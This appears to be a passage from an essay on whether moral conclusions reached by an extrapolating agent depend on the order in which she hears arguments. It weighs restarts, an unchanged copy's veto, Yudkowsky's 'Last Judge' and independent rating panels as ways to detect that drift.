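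Restarting can only reveal that a conclusion depended on something that happened after the save. Suppose Anna condemns the eggs after hearing arguments A, B and C in that order, but reaches the opposite verdict if she goes back to the beginning and hears B first. If she saved her state only after hearing A, she will condemn the eggs whichever of B and C she hears next, and would wrongly conclude that order had no effect. Similarly, a human being would have to return to some point in childhood to undo the effect of the arguments she grew up with.

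The agent's later self may also see no need to restart, because her conclusion looks right to her, so it would be safer to schedule the restart in advance than to leave the decision to her. The restored self should not know what the later self concluded, or she may try to reach the same conclusion. If the two reach different conclusions, restarting does not show which to believe.

### Giving an unchanged copy a veto

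Someone could also keep a copy of the original agent and let it reject the final result. This would catch drift, like Gandhi's, that every intermediate self approved. Unlike a fixed stopping point, the copy could respond to a result that nobody foresaw.

But a veto is a poor test for order-dependence. Anna's original self was undecided about eggs, so she might accept either verdict her six copies reached. She would object only if the result repelled her, and it might repel her because it was better than her current views. Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans of 1800 their country in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

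Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the outcome of the extrapolation and say only yes or no before the AI acted on it. The judge could stop the process but not steer it. Repeated vetoes would weaken this restriction, because a judge who can keep rejecting results can wait for one that suits him. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which would let the judge choose one outcome from three, or 1.6 bits of influence. Sixteen attempts would give the judge 4 bits.

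It is also hard to decide how much to tell an unchanged copy. If Anna's copy sees only the final values, she may reject them because she does not understand them. If she hears all the arguments that led to those values, in the same order, the arguments may change her as they changed Anna, and she would then no longer be an independent check.

### Judges who have not accepted the earlier arguments

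Outsiders could judge each argument along the way instead of the final result. In the example, a copy who has heard nothing counts the farmer's reply as −2.5, while a copy who has already accepted A counts it as −1.25. Comparing the two ratings would reveal the discount, which the vote among the six copies did not. If fresh copies rated all three arguments, their ratings would add up to −0.5, the result that the majority missed.

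Adding up separate ratings can be misleading, however, because one argument may properly affect the force of another, as the inspector's praise of the farm affected the force of the neighbour's. A moral argument may also use the conclusion of an earlier one as a premise. For example, people who do not think that hens matter will rate an argument against crowded sheds as weak, but their ratings are not evidence of whether Anna is judging it fairly.

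The judges should therefore assess each argument assuming the earlier conclusions are true. They might answer, "If a hen's suffering matters, how strongly does this count against the sheds?" If Anna still rates the argument much higher than they do, she may be judging it by a changed standard. She may also have noticed something they missed, so she should first tell them about any flaws or rival explanations she has found.

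The judges' own histories can also bias them. A panel of people who grew up on farms could give the farmer's reply too much weight, much as Anna's history leads her to give it too little. Anna could include some judges who had accepted the opposite arguments first and compare the two groups' ratings. If the ratings did not differ, she would have some evidence that the order had not affected how either group judged the reply, but the comparison would not reveal a bias that both groups had learned before they heard any of the arguments.
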